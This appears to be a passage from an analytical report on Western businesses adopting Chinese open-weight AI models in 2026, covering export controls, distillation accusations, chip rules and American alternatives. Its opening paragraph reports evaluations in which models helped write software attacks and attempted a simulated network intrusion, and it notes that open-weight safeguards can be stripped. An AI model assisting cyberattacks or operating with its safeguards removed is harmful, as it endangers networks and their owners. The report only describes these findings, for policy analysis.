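Weak safeguards against helping with cyberattacks matter more to governments than to most customers. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests of writing software attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either, and K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. These weaknesses don't put a law firm at risk when it uses K3 to review contracts, but they give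 officials a reason to restrict the model.

### Losing access to a closed model

In June 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos for more than two weeks after the Trump administration put export controls on them, according to Chan and O'Brien. Fortune describes the measure more narrowly, as a suspension of foreign access. Under either account, a company in Berlin that had built a product on Fable would have needed a replacement immediately, while one running downloaded weights could have continued operating.

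Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing platform Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". This opening probably wasn't large, since DeepSeek's big gains on Vercel's gateway began in May, and even in July Fable was only a small part of what American businesses bought from Anthropic. The suspension gave companies a good reason to have a second supplier, but that supplier could as easily be OpenAI or Google as Z.ai. But for a European company worried about American export controls in general, an open-weight model offers better protection than another American API.

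### What Washington has considered and done

In July, after Kimi K3 came out, the administration considered restricting Chinese models too. Its options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for the models' makers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes similar plans that officials had dropped earlier. One would have made American hosts liable for security breaches. Another would have put several Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, effectively ending American access unless the government granted a licence.

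Such measures would affect some models more than others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that companies lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls can work only at certain chokepoints. American clouds are an obvious one. A ban on doing business with Moonshot could stop large clouds from selling K3, because its licence requires them to make an agreement with the company. A similar ban on DeepSeek might not stop them from hosting V4.1-Flash, whose MIT License requires no such agreement. Developers with private copies could keep using either model unless the law also banned that, although few could afford the hardware for K3.

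The administration backed off after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others objected. Several of these companies earn money when people use open-weight models, by selling chips or hosting the models, so Chinese models have powerful American defenders. But diplomacy may have been part of the reason, since industry officials had expected no harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the administration still hadn't put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List by mid-October.

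Congress has taken a narrower approach. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop the federal government from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. It would also bar models substantially derived from theirs, probably including Composer 2.5 and Thomson-1. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote. A start-up that sells only to restaurants could ignore both, but a software company with federal customers would have to maintain a separate version for them or avoid Chinese models altogether, which many would presumably do because it's simpler.

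Even without a ban, a government security standard could also discourage use if Chinese models kept failing it. An article in Just Security proposes such a standard and claims that no Chinese model would come close to passing, though GLM-5.2's results on hijacking make that less certain. NIST standards aren't binding by themselves, but a cautious bank might follow them as if they were.

### Whether China will keep supplying new models

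Western developers can keep the weights they already have, but they rarely stick with a model for long. On Vercel's gateway, a model loses half its use in about six weeks. A lasting shift to Chinese models therefore depends on a steady supply of new ones.

In July the administration accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, or training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the accusation could become the basis for acting against Chinese companies without broadly limiting open-weight models. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported that month. The accusation made sanctions more likely and gave corporate lawyers another reason to reject Chinese models, though it didn't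 take any model away from Western developers.

Anthropic's response could matter more. According to Zhou, the company changed how Claude handles conversation histories and banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it says outsiders can now extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, their next models will fall further behind. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Anthropic's defences may also inconvenience honest customers, since its detection system sometimes flags the wrong account.

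The November chip rule is a more direct threat to supply. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes it as a way to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that it increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres in other countries. Western developers can still use every Chinese model now available. But unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses remote access to advanced American chips.

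A delay that long would leave Kimi's customers further behind the best closed models. If a new Kimi model is three months behind when it comes out and the next major one arrives six months later, customers are at most about nine months behind. With a year between releases, they would be up to 15 months behind. That might be fine for sorting invoices, but it would be a serious handicap in coding, where customers change models within weeks.

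China could also restrict supply. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts expected Beijing to weigh the security risks of releasing such capable models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Western developers could keep using weights already released, but Chinese companies might need permission to publish some future ones. If Beijing refused, Western developers might be able to use those models only through a Chinese API, the option that worries Western companies most.

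Money is a less immediate problem, because DeepSeek's prices look sustainable. Its API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Fortune, citing The Information, so it was charging far more than it cost to answer requests even before its August price rise. But the company as a whole still lost 715 million yuan, one and a half times its revenue, so it depends on investors to train new models.

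In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and a deal could give it a steadier income. A deal would let companies buy K3 through cloud contracts they already have, without sending data to Moonshot. It could also raise the price, since Moonshot would take a share of the revenue. A ban on American clouds dealing with Chinese developers would end the talks.

### American models that could take their place

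If Chinese models became unavailable, American companies could still choose from a growing list of open-weight models. The strongest at the start of December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 84 days further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra are other options. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Zhou reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each query, which reduces the cost of running it. European companies that want to avoid both American and Chinese models can use Mistral's Large 4.

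In August, Fortune reported that recent American releases had generally not matched K3's size or its appeal to developers. Ergo and Beam have since given developers better options. A further lag of 84 days shouldn't matter much to anyone who just wants a good enough model, but price might.

The supply of American open-weight models may also be more dependable than it was when Meta was the main source. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and benefits when more people run models on its chips. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo. Neither company needs to charge a high price for access to a model to justify releasing it. But Meta also had good reasons to publish Llama, and its models still fell behind.

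Some American models were developed partly with Chinese ones. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, so the Senate's rule on derived models, read strictly, might bar the Pentagon from using Inkling. Buyers subject to that rule would have to check how a model was trained as well as who released it.

### Signs of a lasting shift

If the open-weight share on Databricks is still around 30% in mid-2027, after several more closed models as successful as Opus 5.5, it will be hard to call the shift a brief enthusiasm. A fall to 15% would suggest that many companies had been experimenting, or that they had moved routine work back to cheap closed models.

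OpenRouter could produce better evidence by repeating the 2025 retention analysis for open-weight models as a group. The analysis would follow customers who moved most of their tokens to these models in summer 2026 and count how many still used open-weight models for most of their tokens a year later. A customer who switched from DeepSeek to Ergo would count as retained. Separate results for the United States and Europe would show whether the shift is mainly American.

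Investments that are expensive to undo would also suggest that the shift will last. If Thomson Reuters extends Thomson-1 to its other products, Harvey puts Tenet into production, and other companies spend similar sums training their own versions, they will lose more by returning to Claude than a developer who can switch by editing one line of code.

A restriction on Chinese models would be the clearest test of whether developers want open weights or mainly low prices. If American hosts had to drop Kimi and DeepSeek and most of that traffic moved to Ergo, Beam and Nemotron, the lasting shift would be to open-weight models in general. If the traffic moved to GPT-6 Luna instead, that would mean customers had mostly wanted a low price.
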